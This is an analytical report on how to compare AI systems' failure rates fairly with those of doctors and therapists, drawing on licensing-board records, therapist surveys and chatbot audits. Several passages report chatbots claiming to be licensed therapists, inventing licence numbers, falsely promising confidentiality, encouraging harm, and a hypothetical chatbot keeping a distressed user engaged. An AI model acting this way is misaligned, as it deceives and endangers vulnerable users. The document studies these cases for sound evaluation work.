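# Fair comparison baselines when judging AI against human professionals' failure rates

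## What makes a comparison of failure rates fair

Comparing the failure rates of AI systems and human professionals means asking how often each does harm, or fails to prevent it, in the same kind of work. This question has become practical in medicine and psychotherapy. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that nearly half of people with mental health conditions turn to such models for help. Clinicians miss diagnoses and give bad advice, and a few abuse their patients. Chatbots invent facts, and lawsuits allege that some have encouraged suicide.

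A failure rate is the number of failures of a given kind divided by the number of times they could have happened. The base rate is how often a failure happens across a whole population. A fair comparison would compare the AI's base rate with the professionals'. People more often compare a chatbot's worst transcript with an ordinary therapist, or a model's average test score with a doctor who abused patients.

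*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, is an example of the first habit. It describes a chatbot that advised a hypothetical recovering addict to take methamphetamine and another that encouraged a child to kill his parents over limits on screen time. It says that licensed professionals who gave similar advice would likely be violating their duty to the patient. That is surely right, but this duty is a standard therapists are supposed to meet, and the editorial gives no figure for how often they fail to meet it.

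Some of the best-known bad transcripts also come from tests. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Dangers of AI in Mental Health Care* describes one test in which researchers gave chatbots a real therapy transcript, followed by a message the researchers had written. In the message, a user who has just lost a job asks which New York bridges are taller than 25 metres. The chatbot Noni expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. The reply shows that this failure can happen, but not how often real users write such messages or how a sample of working therapists would have responded to the same one.

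### Four pairings

There are two sides and two kinds of case, so there are four ways to pair them.

| | Typical human conduct | Worst human conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI conduct | Like for like: compares average risk, the expected harm per occasion of use | Makes AI look safer than it is |
| Worst AI conduct | Makes AI look more dangerous than it is | Like for like: compares tail risk, the chance and size of the rare, very bad outcomes |

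A fair comparison of worst cases must also account for how many cases each side has. The worst of a million conversations will usually be worse than the worst of a thousand visits, even if the two are equally safe, because a larger sample contains more extreme cases. So the comparison has to use the same denominator for both, for instance deaths per million conversations and deaths per million visits.

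The mixed pairings do have uses. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), an article on legal accountability for AI, holds that the law gives absolute numbers priority over percentages, and that "even a single case matters." That seems correct for deciding whether a company wronged somebody. A court doesn't acquit a surgeon because most of his other patients lived. But a single case cannot settle which of two sources of care a patient should prefer, because that depends on their failure rates.

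### The four parts of a failure rate

A failure rate depends on four things: what counts as a failure, the exposure (the denominator, such as visits, conversations or miles), the severity threshold for counting a failure, and the detection rate (the share of real failures that the data capture). Two rates are comparable only if all four match or somebody has corrected for the differences.

Researchers on self-driving cars have studied this problem in detail, and much of their method carries over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no measurements of its own, draws a similar list of mismatches from driving data and argues that it applies to any deployed AI system, including medical ones. Its central claim, which is hard to dispute, is that a data source can record exactly the events it exists to record and still be useless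 for ranking two systems.

The same definition of failure can cover different events for human and AI drivers, as it does with crashes after which the car is towed away. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) point this out in *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations from a group that included staff of the driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise. A human-driven car usually needs a tow because the damage stops it from driving, while a driverless car may need one after a light knock to a sensor.

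Failure rates are harder to compare when they come from chatbot transcripts. Morrin et al. (2026) note that similar language can reflect very different internal states, and that the relationship between disturbed talk and real-world harm is nonlinear. Counting alarming sentences in transcripts therefore measures something different from counting injured patients in a survey. Counting only bad advice can also miss most of the severe errors. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on questions that physicians had sent to specialists, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where a system left out an action that the specialists considered appropriate.

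Exposure can move a figure by orders of magnitude without a single event changing. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. They found three in which a user mentioned self-injury and Ash gave no crisis resources. The same three failures yield very different rates:

- 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations
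- 0.38% of the 800 that an AI screener had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-injury
- 3.75% of the 80 in which clinicians confirmed a risk that the product's separate safety classifier had missed

The paper also reports that Ash gave direct answers 11.27% of the time, on average, to a published set of 30 questions about suicide. This figure is about 750 times the 0.015%, but that ratio doesn't measure how much tests overstate the danger, because the two rates measure different things. The 11.27% is the rate of direct answers, including answers to questions that clinicians had rated as low risk, while the 0.015% is the rate of missing crisis resources.

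Mismatched units are a less obvious problem. A crash usually involves more than one vehicle, so crashes per mile and crash-involved vehicles per mile are different quantities. Scanlon and colleagues report that the two differ by a factor of 1.8 in national data, and that some comparisons had used crashes for human drivers and crash-involved vehicles for driverless cars. The equivalent mistake in medicine would be to divide one side's failures by patients and the other's by visits.

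A fair comparison also requires similar cases. In *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, Kabrel (2025) observes that chatbot trials mostly enrol people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety, often exclude severe or high-risk cases, and recruit through social media and apps. Human therapists also see people who arrive in crisis. If a chatbot tested on the trial group had the same failure rate as a therapist whose patients included people in crisis, the therapist would probably be doing better.

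The denominator of a failure rate is often missing. Even in driving, exposure data are in practice available for only a few operators, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Companies that run chatbots hold the equivalent figures for real user conversations, and outsiders depend on what those companies choose to publish.

Severity thresholds distort comparisons most where minor events are common. In one analysis of Waymo's crashes that Scanlon and colleagues discuss, 48% involved an estimated change in speed of less than one mile per hour, so excluding those crashes would roughly halve the company's crash rate. In medicine, the threshold depends on someone's judgement. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of the decisions that AI systems make on the way to a diagnosis, compared an AI judge's ratings of potential harm with a clinical reference standard. The AI judge rated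 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical standard. Of the decisions that the AI judge rated severe, 71.0% were less severe under the clinical standard. A study that graded AI with an automated judge and doctors with a human panel could therefore report a twofold difference in safety that came entirely from the graders.

The detection rate is the part that people most often forget. Leaving false alarms aside,

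recorded failure rate = true failure rate × detection rate.

If one source catches 90% of failures and another catches 1%, two equally safe services will appear to differ ninetyfold. Scanlon and colleagues describe a real gap in crash reporting. A US federal order required operators of driverless cars to report every crash with any property damage, injury or death, but police hear of fewer than half of human drivers' crashes that cause damage or injury, and about a third of injury crashes go unreported. With chatbots, the AI's failures can be the ones undercounted. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes every report of AI harm as a minimum because no system yet tracks such harms. Even the Ash audit gives only a lower bound, because clinicians read only the conversations that the software had flagged but the safety classifier had not.

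Studies of self-driving cars show how much such mismatches can distort a comparison. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a 2018 study that compared 42 collisions from California's self-driving reports with federal crash data for human drivers and estimated that the cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a 2026 analysis in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crash involvements per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars improved a great deal between the two studies, so method cannot explain the whole reversal. Still, the later comparison is fairer because it matched place, period and reporting threshold, and the width of the earlier study's range was itself a reason to doubt its estimate.

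### Misconduct and error

Misconduct is a breach of professional duty, such as sexual contact with a patient. An honest error is a mistake, such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong dose, by someone trying to do the job properly. The two have different causes and remedies and appear in different sources. A count of abusive doctors is therefore a poor measure of how often doctors are wrong, and it is not a fair baseline for a chatbot's factual mistakes.

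In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between mistakes and misalignment in AI systems. A system makes a mistake when it causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so. It is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include even a bias the model absorbed in training. Mistakes correspond fairly well to honest errors by professionals. Misalignment is a looser match for misconduct, because it is judged against the developer's intent, while a clinician's conduct is judged against the duty to the patient. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot holds on to a distressed user who needs a doctor, it has done what its developer wanted, so it is not misaligned by this definition. A therapist who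 did the same to keep a paying client would be guilty of misconduct.

The forensic editorial includes cases that are hard to classify. It cites reporting that chatbots from Character AI and Meta claimed to be licensed therapists, invented licence numbers, and told users that their chats were confidential, although the companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the chats for training and marketing. If a human invented a licence, it would be fraud. The editorial explains that the model produces statistically likely text and cannot tell true from false, which would make the invention a mistake in Shah and colleagues' terms. The false promise of privacy looks more like a failing of the company. When counting failures, it seems best to sort them by the act, so that a false claim to a licence is the same failure whoever makes it, and to leave what the system knew to those who assign blame.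 Some acts will still have no counterpart. For example, a chatbot cannot touch anyone, so it scores zero on sexual contact whatever its other faults.

Errors of equal size may also differ in how dangerous they are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which sets out what an evaluation of legal AI tools should measure, calls for failure rates for each task and an account of how AI errors differ from human ones. It quotes a pro bono organisation's complaint that the tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. If users check an AI's answer less often than a junior colleague's, the same error rate will do more harm.

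### Comparators

The comparator is whoever or whatever the AI is measured against, and each possible choice answers a different question.

- The average clinician: would total harm rise or fall if AI took over a typical share of the work?
- A competent clinician: does the AI meet the standard that a profession expects of its members?
- The best clinician: how much worse is the AI than the best care anyone can give?
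- The clinician actually available: would this patient, here and today, do better with the AI?
- No care: is the AI better than nothing?

The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on self-driving cars, treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than average, since average drivers include distracted and drunk ones. The best-known statement of the fourth comparator, the best available human, is One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*, a newsletter post that the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick wrote when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. He added that many people have no human available. This is common in mental health, where *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, puts the share of people who receive no care at up to 85%, especially in poorer countries.

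The same AI can look better or worse depending on what it is compared with. In a trial by Kuta et al. (2026), a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced depression scores more than a control condition did, but did not significantly outperform ordinary ChatGPT. A company could report only the first comparison and still be telling the truth. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical "do nothing" option in their test, and it carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, against 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models. But these were cases on which a physician had already wanted a specialist's advice, so doing nothing would presumably cause less harm in an ordinary week of visits. Doing better than no care also doesn't show that the AI is good enough for someone who could ask a doctor.

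"Human performance" is also measured on a particular sample of people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes part of the contradiction among headlines comparing AI with human ability to the mix of tasks and the choice of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and how much time they had.

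### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 clinicians hold 1,000,000 visits in a year. 1,000 of those visits are harmful, and one leads a licensing board to discipline the clinician. An AI holds 1,000,000 conversations. Researchers select 1,000 of them because the AI is likely to fail in them, and it fails in 20%, or 200. It also fails in 0.05% of the remaining 999,000, or about 500, for a total of about 700 failures.

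Overall, the AI fails in 0.07% of conversations and the clinicians in 0.1% of visits, so the AI's failure rate is 30% lower. A critic who instead compares the AI's failure rate on hard cases (20%) with the clinicians' discipline rate (one in a million visits, or 0.0001%) will find the AI 200,000 times worse. Choosing hard cases inflates the AI's rate about 286 times, from 0.07% to 20%, and counting only discipline shrinks the clinicians' rate 1,000 times. Multiplying these two factors by the true ratio of 0.7 gives about 200,000.

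The same numbers allow other bad comparisons. The AI has 700 failures and the average clinician has one, so the AI looks 700 times worse per practitioner, but it did the work of 1,000 people. The share of clinicians who were disciplined, one in 1,000 or 0.1%, looks close to the AI's 0.07% failure rate, but the two percentages measure unrelated things.

The fair result also depends on somebody having found every failure on both sides, and on the failures being equally severe. If the clinicians' 1,000 is complete but the AI's 700 is less than 70% of its real failures, the AI is more dangerous. The totals also don't show who does better on which cases. Suppose the clinicians met 1,000 equally hard cases and failed in 10% of them. That would be 100 failures, leaving 900 in the other 999,000 visits, a rate of about 0.09%. The AI would then fail twice as often on the hard cases and a little over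 40% less often on the rest. Sending the hard cases to clinicians and the rest to the AI would give about 600 failures in a million visits, fewer than either would produce alone, provided that somebody could tell in advance which cases were hard.

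## What licensing-board records show about clinician misconduct

Every US state has at least one board that licenses doctors and can take the licence away. Boards publish their decisions, but these are an imperfect baseline for judging AI misconduct against that of doctors. The records leave out a lot of misconduct, because somebody has to complain and the board has to prove the case. They also include many cases that don't involve misconduct, because boards act against doctors for incompetence, illness and poor record-keeping as well.

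### From complaint to discipline

A case usually starts when a patient, a colleague, a hospital or another state's board reports a doctor. The board investigates, may hold a hearing, and can then issue an order. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*, these orders range from requiring a training course to revoking the doctor's licence, and boards also issue them for administrative lapses such as renewing a licence late.

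California's board has more licensees than any other. Its complaint unit reads each complaint first and passes some on to investigators. If the investigators find enough evidence, the case goes to the state Attorney General, whose office can file formal charges, called an accusation. The counts below come from the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025. Doctors then held 155,303 active California licences.

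| Stage | Number | Per 100 complaints | Per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,707 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Sent to investigators | 1,012 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Sent to the Attorney General | 445 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Accusations filed | 239 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Disciplinary actions, from reprimand upwards | 364 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Revocations and surrenders only | 126 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The rows count partly different groups of cases. Of the complaints the unit closed that year, 2,755 had arrived in an earlier year, and the disciplinary actions mostly concern even older cases. The actions outnumber the accusations partly because 55 actions followed breaches of an earlier probation and 11 were probationary licences for new applicants. The percentages therefore show roughly how steeply the numbers fall, not the chance that a given complaint succeeds.

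Most complaints ended at the first stage. The Medical Board of California's *Board Enforcement Data* (2025) breaks down the 7,584 that the complaint unit closed without further action:

- 2,007 had insufficient or inadequate evidence
- 1,586 were outside the board's jurisdiction
- 1,489 involved no violation of the law on medical practice
- 1,439 lapsed because the complainant did not respond
- 644 duplicated another complaint
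- 419 closed for other reasons

Only the 1,489 amount to a finding in the doctor's favour. The complaints that failed for lack of evidence or a reply make up 45% of the closures, and nobody knows how many of them were true. California doesn't seem unusual in this. *Time to End Physician Sexual Misconduct, Says Public Citizen’s Health Research Group* (AbuDagga, 2019) cites a 2006 federally funded report in which only 1.5% of complaints to medical boards reached a formal hearing.

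Newer figures show that complaints and discipline are only loosely connected. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) reports that complaints rose by 24% to about 12,000 in the year to June 2026, while revocations and surrenders barely changed, at 130. This is partly because cases take a long time. Those that went through the Attorney General's office took 3.1 years on average, so discipline in 2026 mostly concerns what doctors did in 2023 or earlier. Developers replace AI models much faster than that, so a board's latest figures and a current model's test results describe different periods.

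Some of what boards do never becomes public. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,938 new cases, 230 adverse public actions and 459 private letters of concern. The board uses private action for possible violations that it settles confidentially, often because the evidence is thin. A researcher who counts only public actions will therefore miss twice as many cases in which the board had some concern about the clinician. Even among the 230, only 56 revoked, suspended or limited a licence or ended in its surrender. (These figures include physician assistants and a few smaller professions.)

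The public actions also mix misconduct with error, so a board's total can't serve as a base rate for abuse or exploitation. Negligence and incompetence account for 136 of California's 364 actions in 2024-25, the largest group by far. Another 60 concern a doctor's own illness or substance use, and 21 concern sexual misconduct. In North Carolina, quality of care was a cause in 99 adverse actions and sexual misconduct in 20.

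### The national rate of serious discipline

Licensing boards must report adverse actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal repository that has collected reports since September 1990. Hospitals must also report when they restrict a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days, and insurers must report malpractice payments. The data bank's staff make no findings of their own. Boards and hospitals can look up a named doctor, but the public gets only an anonymised file.

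The consumer group Public Citizen uses that file to rank the boards. Its *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024) counts an action as serious if it had "a clear impact on a physician's ability to practice". This covers revocations, suspensions, restrictions, refusals to renew a licence, and licences that doctors gave up or limited while under investigation. Oshel and Steinbrook left out probation, arguing that its conditions, such as having a chaperone attend pelvic examinations, are mostly unenforceable and often don't affect a doctor's practice.

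By this definition, the country's 64 medical boards took 1,289 serious actions in 2021, 1,250 in 2022 and 1,196 in 2023. They averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 licensees, down from the 2019 to 2021 average of 0.92. Actions fell while the number of licensees grew.

The count of serious actions depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards* gives a federation count of 8,813 board actions of all kinds in 2017, about six times the 1,489 that Public Citizen counted as serious that year. In California's 2024-25 figures, adding ordinary probation alone to revocations, surrenders and suspensions would nearly double the total, from 132 to 254. Public Citizen's own researchers have not always excluded probation. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* (AbuDagga, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016), which Oshel co-wrote, classed it as serious.

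California's board recorded 130 revocations and surrenders in 2025-26, or about 0.84 per 1,000 licences, using the previous year's licence count. Public Citizen's figure for the same board in 2021 to 2023 was 0.73. The two sources count differently, so the difference is not good evidence of a rise. The board recorded 125 revocations and surrenders in each of the fiscal years 2022-23 and 2023-24, while Public Citizen found only 94 serious actions of any kind in the calendar year 2023. Part of that gap may come from doctors who gave up their licences while on probation, since the board includes them in its total.

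### Why Ohio's rate is eleven times Indiana's

Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 licensees, the highest rate among the boards with at least 5,000 licensees. Indiana's took 0.17, the lowest. Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the gap to differences between the boards, because they see no reason to think doctors in Ohio behave 11 times worse than those in neighboring Indiana.

Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter discipline, acknowledges that this is an assumption. But its tables contain better evidence. Pennsylvania's MD board, with almost 56,000 licensees, took 84 serious actions in 2017, 30 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. The data bank confirmed to Public Citizen that the board had reported no serious actions for 2023. It is very hard to believe that none of Pennsylvania's doctors deserved serious discipline that year.

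The boards' own reports contain similar jumps. North Carolina took 36 adverse actions involving medical records in 2025, compared with two the year before. California issued 609 citations in 2025-26, up from 179, and 569 of them came from audits of whether doctors had completed their continuing education. In both cases, a change in what the board looked for or how its staff coded cases is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in doctors' behavior.

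Other explanations don't account for the whole gap between Ohio and Indiana. The gap is too large to be chance, since Indiana took 16 serious actions in three years and would have taken about 175 at Ohio's rate. Some of it may arise because the rates count all licence holders, many of whom practise in other states. A third of the doctors with a North Carolina licence have an address outside the state, and a board presumably hears few complaints about doctors who see no patients there. But this would explain the whole gap only if about nine in ten of Indiana's licence holders practised outside the state and all of Ohio's practised inside it. Conduct probably differs somewhat between states because doctors' ages and specialties differ, but enforcement looks like a much larger factor.

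Detection rates must therefore vary widely between boards, which matters to anyone using board data as a base rate. If doctors in Ohio and Indiana behave equally badly and Ohio's actions were all justified, Indiana's board catches at most 9% of the conduct that deserves serious discipline, and the average board at most 45%. These figures are upper limits because Ohio's board misses cases too. Kentucky's board took 2.29 serious actions per 1,000 licensees in 2017 to 2019, and Oshel and Steinbrook say there is no evidence that even this rate is high enough to protect the public.

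Hospital records also suggest that boards leave some misconduct unpunished. Hospitals or similar bodies had reported 17,054 doctors to the data bank after restricting their practice, and only 51.8% of these doctors had ever faced any board action, even a reprimand. The figure was 54.1% among the 933 whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety. Of the 9,837 doctors with five or more malpractice payments, a small group with a disproportionate share of claims, three quarters had faced no board action. A payment is weaker evidence than a hospital's decision because, as the Federation of State Medical Boards points out, insurers sometimes settle without anyone deciding who was at fault. But it would be surprising if nearly half of the doctors judged an immediate threat had given their boards no grounds to act.

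So 0.81 per 1,000 is better read as a floor than as an estimate. It is also a rate per licence per year, while researchers usually report an AI's failures per conversation or per test question. At the 1,000 visits a year assumed in the invented example above, the rate equals one serious action per 1.2 million visits. But one action can cover many failures. Public Citizen's *Only 1,354 Doctors Reported to a National Flagging System Over 15 Years* describes a doctor who had a sexual relationship with 11 patients while prescribing them controlled substances. He would appear once in a count of disciplined doctors but many times in a count of harmful visits.

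### Turning a yearly rate into a career figure

A yearly rate of 0.81 per 1,000 sounds tiny, and it is natural to ask what it means over a working life. Over 35 years, if no doctor is disciplined twice and the rate stays constant,

35 × 0.81 per 1,000 = 28 per 1,000, or about 2.8%.

The 2.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many doctors commit serious misconduct. It is calculated from the yearly rate, so it has the same flaws, including the differences in enforcement between states. The same calculation gives 6.4% with Ohio's rate and 0.6% with Indiana's. The figure also includes doctors whom boards disciplined for incompetence or illness.

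A less obvious problem is that the denominator counts licences rather than people. Public Citizen's average of 1,245 actions a year, at a rate of 0.81 per 1,000, implies a denominator of about 1.54 million. But the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (Young, Pei and colleagues, 2025) counts only 1,082,187 licensed doctors, who hold 1,671,477 licences between them. Of these doctors, 24% have more than one licence.

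Clinicians who hold multiple licences can inflate the numerator too, because one board's action often triggers another's. DC Health's *Medicine Disciplinary Actions 2026* (2026) lists one doctor who surrendered his licence and another whom the board suspended, both on the basis of earlier actions in Maryland. In North Carolina, 32 of the adverse actions in 2025 stemmed at least partly from an out-of-state board's action.

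Two extreme cases put rough limits on the error. If discipline always spreads to every licence a doctor holds, a disciplined doctor with two licences counts twice in both the numerator and the denominator, so 0.81 per 1,000 is also the rate per doctor. If discipline never spreads, the 1,245 actions belong to 1,245 different doctors out of 1.08 million, or 1.15 per 1,000. Over 35 years, these rates give a range of 2.8% to 4.0%, assuming disciplined doctors hold the usual number of licences.

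Repeated discipline would lower these figures. Among the 862 doctors whom boards had reported for sexual misconduct in the 2016 study by AbuDagga and colleagues, 100 had more than one such report, though some of those presumably came from different states responding to the same conduct. The rate also varies over a career. Doctors under 40 were 23.3% of the profession but 9.6% of those with a sexual-misconduct report. Some disciplined doctors also leave medicine early, so a 35-year career is too long an assumption for them.

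A career percentage also covers far more exposure than an AI's score on a test, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 3% of test questions, that is its failure rate per question. The 2.8% is a rate per career, which amounts to 35,000 visits at 1,000 visits a year.

### Sexual misconduct in the data bank

Sexual contact with a patient is clearly misconduct rather than error, so the data-bank studies of it avoid some of the mixing described above. AbuDagga and colleagues found 1,039 doctors with at least one report of sexual misconduct from January 2003 to September 2013, about 1% of doctors with any report in that period. In an update covering 2003 to 2017, Public Citizen found 1,354 such doctors, or 0.2% of US doctors. Of these, 38% still held active licences and hospital privileges in the states where they had been disciplined or had malpractice payments.

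Sindhu, Schaffer and colleagues (2022), in *Honoring the public trust*, counted reports of sexual misconduct rather than doctors. They found 1,721 reports between 2000 and 2019 and give an average of 10.78 per 100,000 licensed physicians per year. That is roughly consistent with 86 reports a year in a workforce of about 850,000 in 2010. AbuDagga puts the US rate of board discipline for sexual misconduct at 9.5 per 10,000 doctors per ten years, which equals 9.5 per 100,000 per year. The 20-year average may be somewhat low because the data bank had no explicit code for sexual misconduct until September 2002.

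These rates are far below those in anonymous surveys, in which 3% to 9% of doctors admit past sexual contact with a patient, according to Sindhu and colleagues. Part of the difference is that the surveys cover a whole career, while these rates cover one year. But even over 35 years, an annual rate of 10.78 per 100,000 adds up to less than 0.4%, about an eighth of the lowest survey figure.

The data bank also indicates more directly how much the boards miss. In the 2016 study, 253 doctors had a hospital sanction or a malpractice payment for sexual misconduct, and 177 of them (70%) had no board action for it. In the update, it was 221 of 317, also 70%. The hospital or the insurer already knew about these doctors, so victims' silence alone can't explain the lack of board discipline.

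The 70% needs some qualification, because a malpractice payment doesn't prove that the doctor did what the patient alleged, and a board may have disciplined the doctor for the same behavior under a different code, such as unprofessional conduct. Also, 27% of the doctors with hospital sanctions for sexual misconduct had harmed only people who were not patients, mainly employees. A researcher comparing doctors' treatment of patients with a chatbot's treatment of users would have to remove those cases.

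The overlap between the two lists also allows a crude estimate of how many doctors are on neither. The boards had acted against 76 of the 253 doctors on the hospital and malpractice list, or 30%. If they act against 30% of all such doctors, the 862 they reported would imply a total of about 2,870, nearly three times the 1,039 on the two lists combined. This method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a doctor's chance of appearing on the other. But a hospital's report can prompt a board to act, which would make the estimate too low, while differences in coding would make it too high. The method also can't account for doctors whose victims never told anyone. The estimate is still a useful reminder that the 1,039 includes only doctors who were reported.

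AbuDagga cites an analysis of discipline by Canadian medical licensing authorities from 2000 to 2009, which found 25.1 disciplinary actions for sexual misconduct per 10,000 doctors per ten years, 2.6 times the US rate. She reads this as a sign that Canadian authorities detect and punish more of the misconduct that occurs, since there is no evidence that Canadian doctors offend more. The reasoning is the same as for Ohio and Indiana, but it has less support here because the two countries have different laws and there is no equivalent of Pennsylvania's fall to zero. If she is right, a chatbot company could make its product look 2.6 times safer relative to doctors by choosing Canada instead of the United States as the comparator.

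### Psychologists, counsellors and social workers

None of these rates applies directly to psychotherapy, because most therapists are not doctors and other boards license them. The physician data include psychiatrists, but the average for all doctors probably understates their rate of sexual misconduct. Sindhu and colleagues describe an earlier study of 761 doctors disciplined for sex-related offences, who were more likely than other doctors to practise psychiatry, child psychiatry, obstetrics and gynaecology, or family medicine. In psychiatry, as in other talking therapies, the patient confides in one person in private, often for months. But physician records don't show whether boards discipline psychologists and counsellors about as often as they discipline psychiatrists.

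The National Practitioner Data Bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026), which covers reports up to June 2026, has separate categories for psychologists and clinical social workers. Mental health counsellors and marriage and family therapists are harder to isolate because the tool groups them with massage therapists, physical therapists and respiratory therapists under "Therapists and Counselors". A rate for that whole group would be a poor measure of misconduct in psychotherapy, since it would count sexual misconduct by massage therapists along with that by counsellors.

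The underlying licence codes distinguish these occupations, so a researcher could count the reports for each one. The tool doesn't give the number of licensed counsellors in each state, which the researcher would need to calculate their discipline rate. The researcher would also have to allow for people who hold two kinds of licence or are licensed in several states. The tool counts a practitioner once in every profession and state where they have a report, so adding up its categories overstates the number of people. Its coverage also varies by profession because reporting requirements have changed over the years, so an apparent rise in discipline among therapists could come from a change in the law.

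## Surveys and record reviews of failures that never reach a board

Researchers have looked for failures that never reach a licensing board by asking clinicians in anonymous surveys what they have done, asking patients what happened to them, and searching medical records for unreported harm. These methods find far more failures than discipline records do, but most of what they find is not misconduct, and some of it is not failure.

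### What therapists admit

Between 1977 and 1994, American researchers published eight national surveys in which therapists said anonymously whether they had ever had sex with a client. *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* (Pope, 2001), an encyclopedia chapter by a psychologist who co-wrote five of the surveys, pooled the answers of 5,148 therapists. About 4.4% reported sex with at least one client (7% of the men and 1.5% of the women).

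| Year | Profession | Return rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Psychologists | 70% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| 1979 | Psychologists | 48% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| 1986 | Psychologists | 58.5% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| 1986 | Psychiatrists | 26% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 1987 | Psychologists | 46% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 1988 | Psychologists | 39.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 1989 | All three professions | 56.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
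| 1994 | Social workers | 45.3% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Most of the researchers mailed a form to 1,000 members of one profession, but they did not all ask the same question. The 1977 figures cover only erotic contact with patients of the opposite sex. About 4% of the men and 1% of the women in that survey reported such contact with a patient of their own sex. Counting relationships that began after therapy ended makes an even bigger difference and can multiply the rate several times. In 1987, 14% of the men reported sex with a former client, about four times the share who reported it with a current client, and in 1989 the figures were 6% for former clients and 0.9% for current ones.

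Pope calculates that the reported rate fell by about 10% a year. Once he allowed for the year of the survey, he found no significant difference between psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. He considers the fall encouraging, but better conduct probably can't explain all of it. The surveys asked about a therapist's whole career, so someone who offended in 1970 should still have answered yes in 1990. If every therapist had stopped offending in 1977, the share with a past offence would have fallen only as offenders retired and new therapists joined. With 35-year careers, retirement alone would remove roughly 3% of the offenders a year. Therapists may also have become less willing to admit to sex with a client, especially as some states made it a crime.

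Anonymous surveys can understate or overstate the rate of offending. Some offenders lie or throw the form away, and those who have already lost their licences may no longer be on the mailing list. *Sexual Attraction to Clients* (Pope, Keith-Spiegel and Tabachnick, 1986) describes a 1938 survey of British psychoanalysts in which 83% replied and none reported sex with a patient, which is hard to believe. But therapists who had never offended may also have ignored a survey that did not seem to concern them, which would inflate the rate. About half the forms came back in a typical survey. If the half who did not reply had never offended, a rate of 4.4% among respondents would fall to 2.2% overall. If they had offended twice as often as those who replied, it would rise to 6.6%.

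The larger problem is that the newest of these surveys is 32 years old, and the respondents were describing conduct that went back decades further. There is little newer evidence. *Psychotherapists' attitudes to intimate and informal behaviour towards clients* (2020) covers 786 therapists in Flanders, 39.8% of those approached, but it concerns what they considered acceptable. The health website Prostate Restored summarises what appear to be the same survey's results on conduct: 3% of therapists had started a sexual relationship with a client, and fewer than 1% had done so during therapy. This second-hand account of one region is only weak evidence that the rate is now lower. *Therapeutic border violations in psychotherapy* (2022), from Austria, puts the share of therapists who commit sexual violations at about 10%. But its own survey collected reports from 330 therapists about patients whom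 earlier therapists had abused, which can't show what share of therapists are abusers.

### What patients report

Patients have less reason than therapists to hide misconduct. In *#patientstoo*, Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021) surveyed a random sample of 2,503 people in Germany, who sealed their answers in an envelope. Among them, 4.5% of the women and 1.4% of the men reported sexual misconduct by a health professional of any kind. This included harassment and unnecessary physical examinations. Thirty-eight people reported sexual contact, and seven of them said it was with a psychotherapist.

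Only 7% to 10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy, or about 175 to 250 people in this sample, so seven cases would mean that 3% to 4% of therapy patients had sexual contact with a therapist. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 4.4% from the American surveys, which is a share of therapists rather than patients. If every therapist treated 500 patients in a career and had sex with two of them, all therapists would be offenders but only 0.4% of patients would be affected.

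So either offenders have far more victims than that, or the German estimate is too high. A few misread questions would distort it, since seven wrong answers among 2,503 people is an error rate of 0.3%. For another German survey, *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (2021), Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues interviewed 244 people who had been in therapy within the past six years. One reported a sexual assault by the therapist. Both samples are too small to establish a rate per patient.

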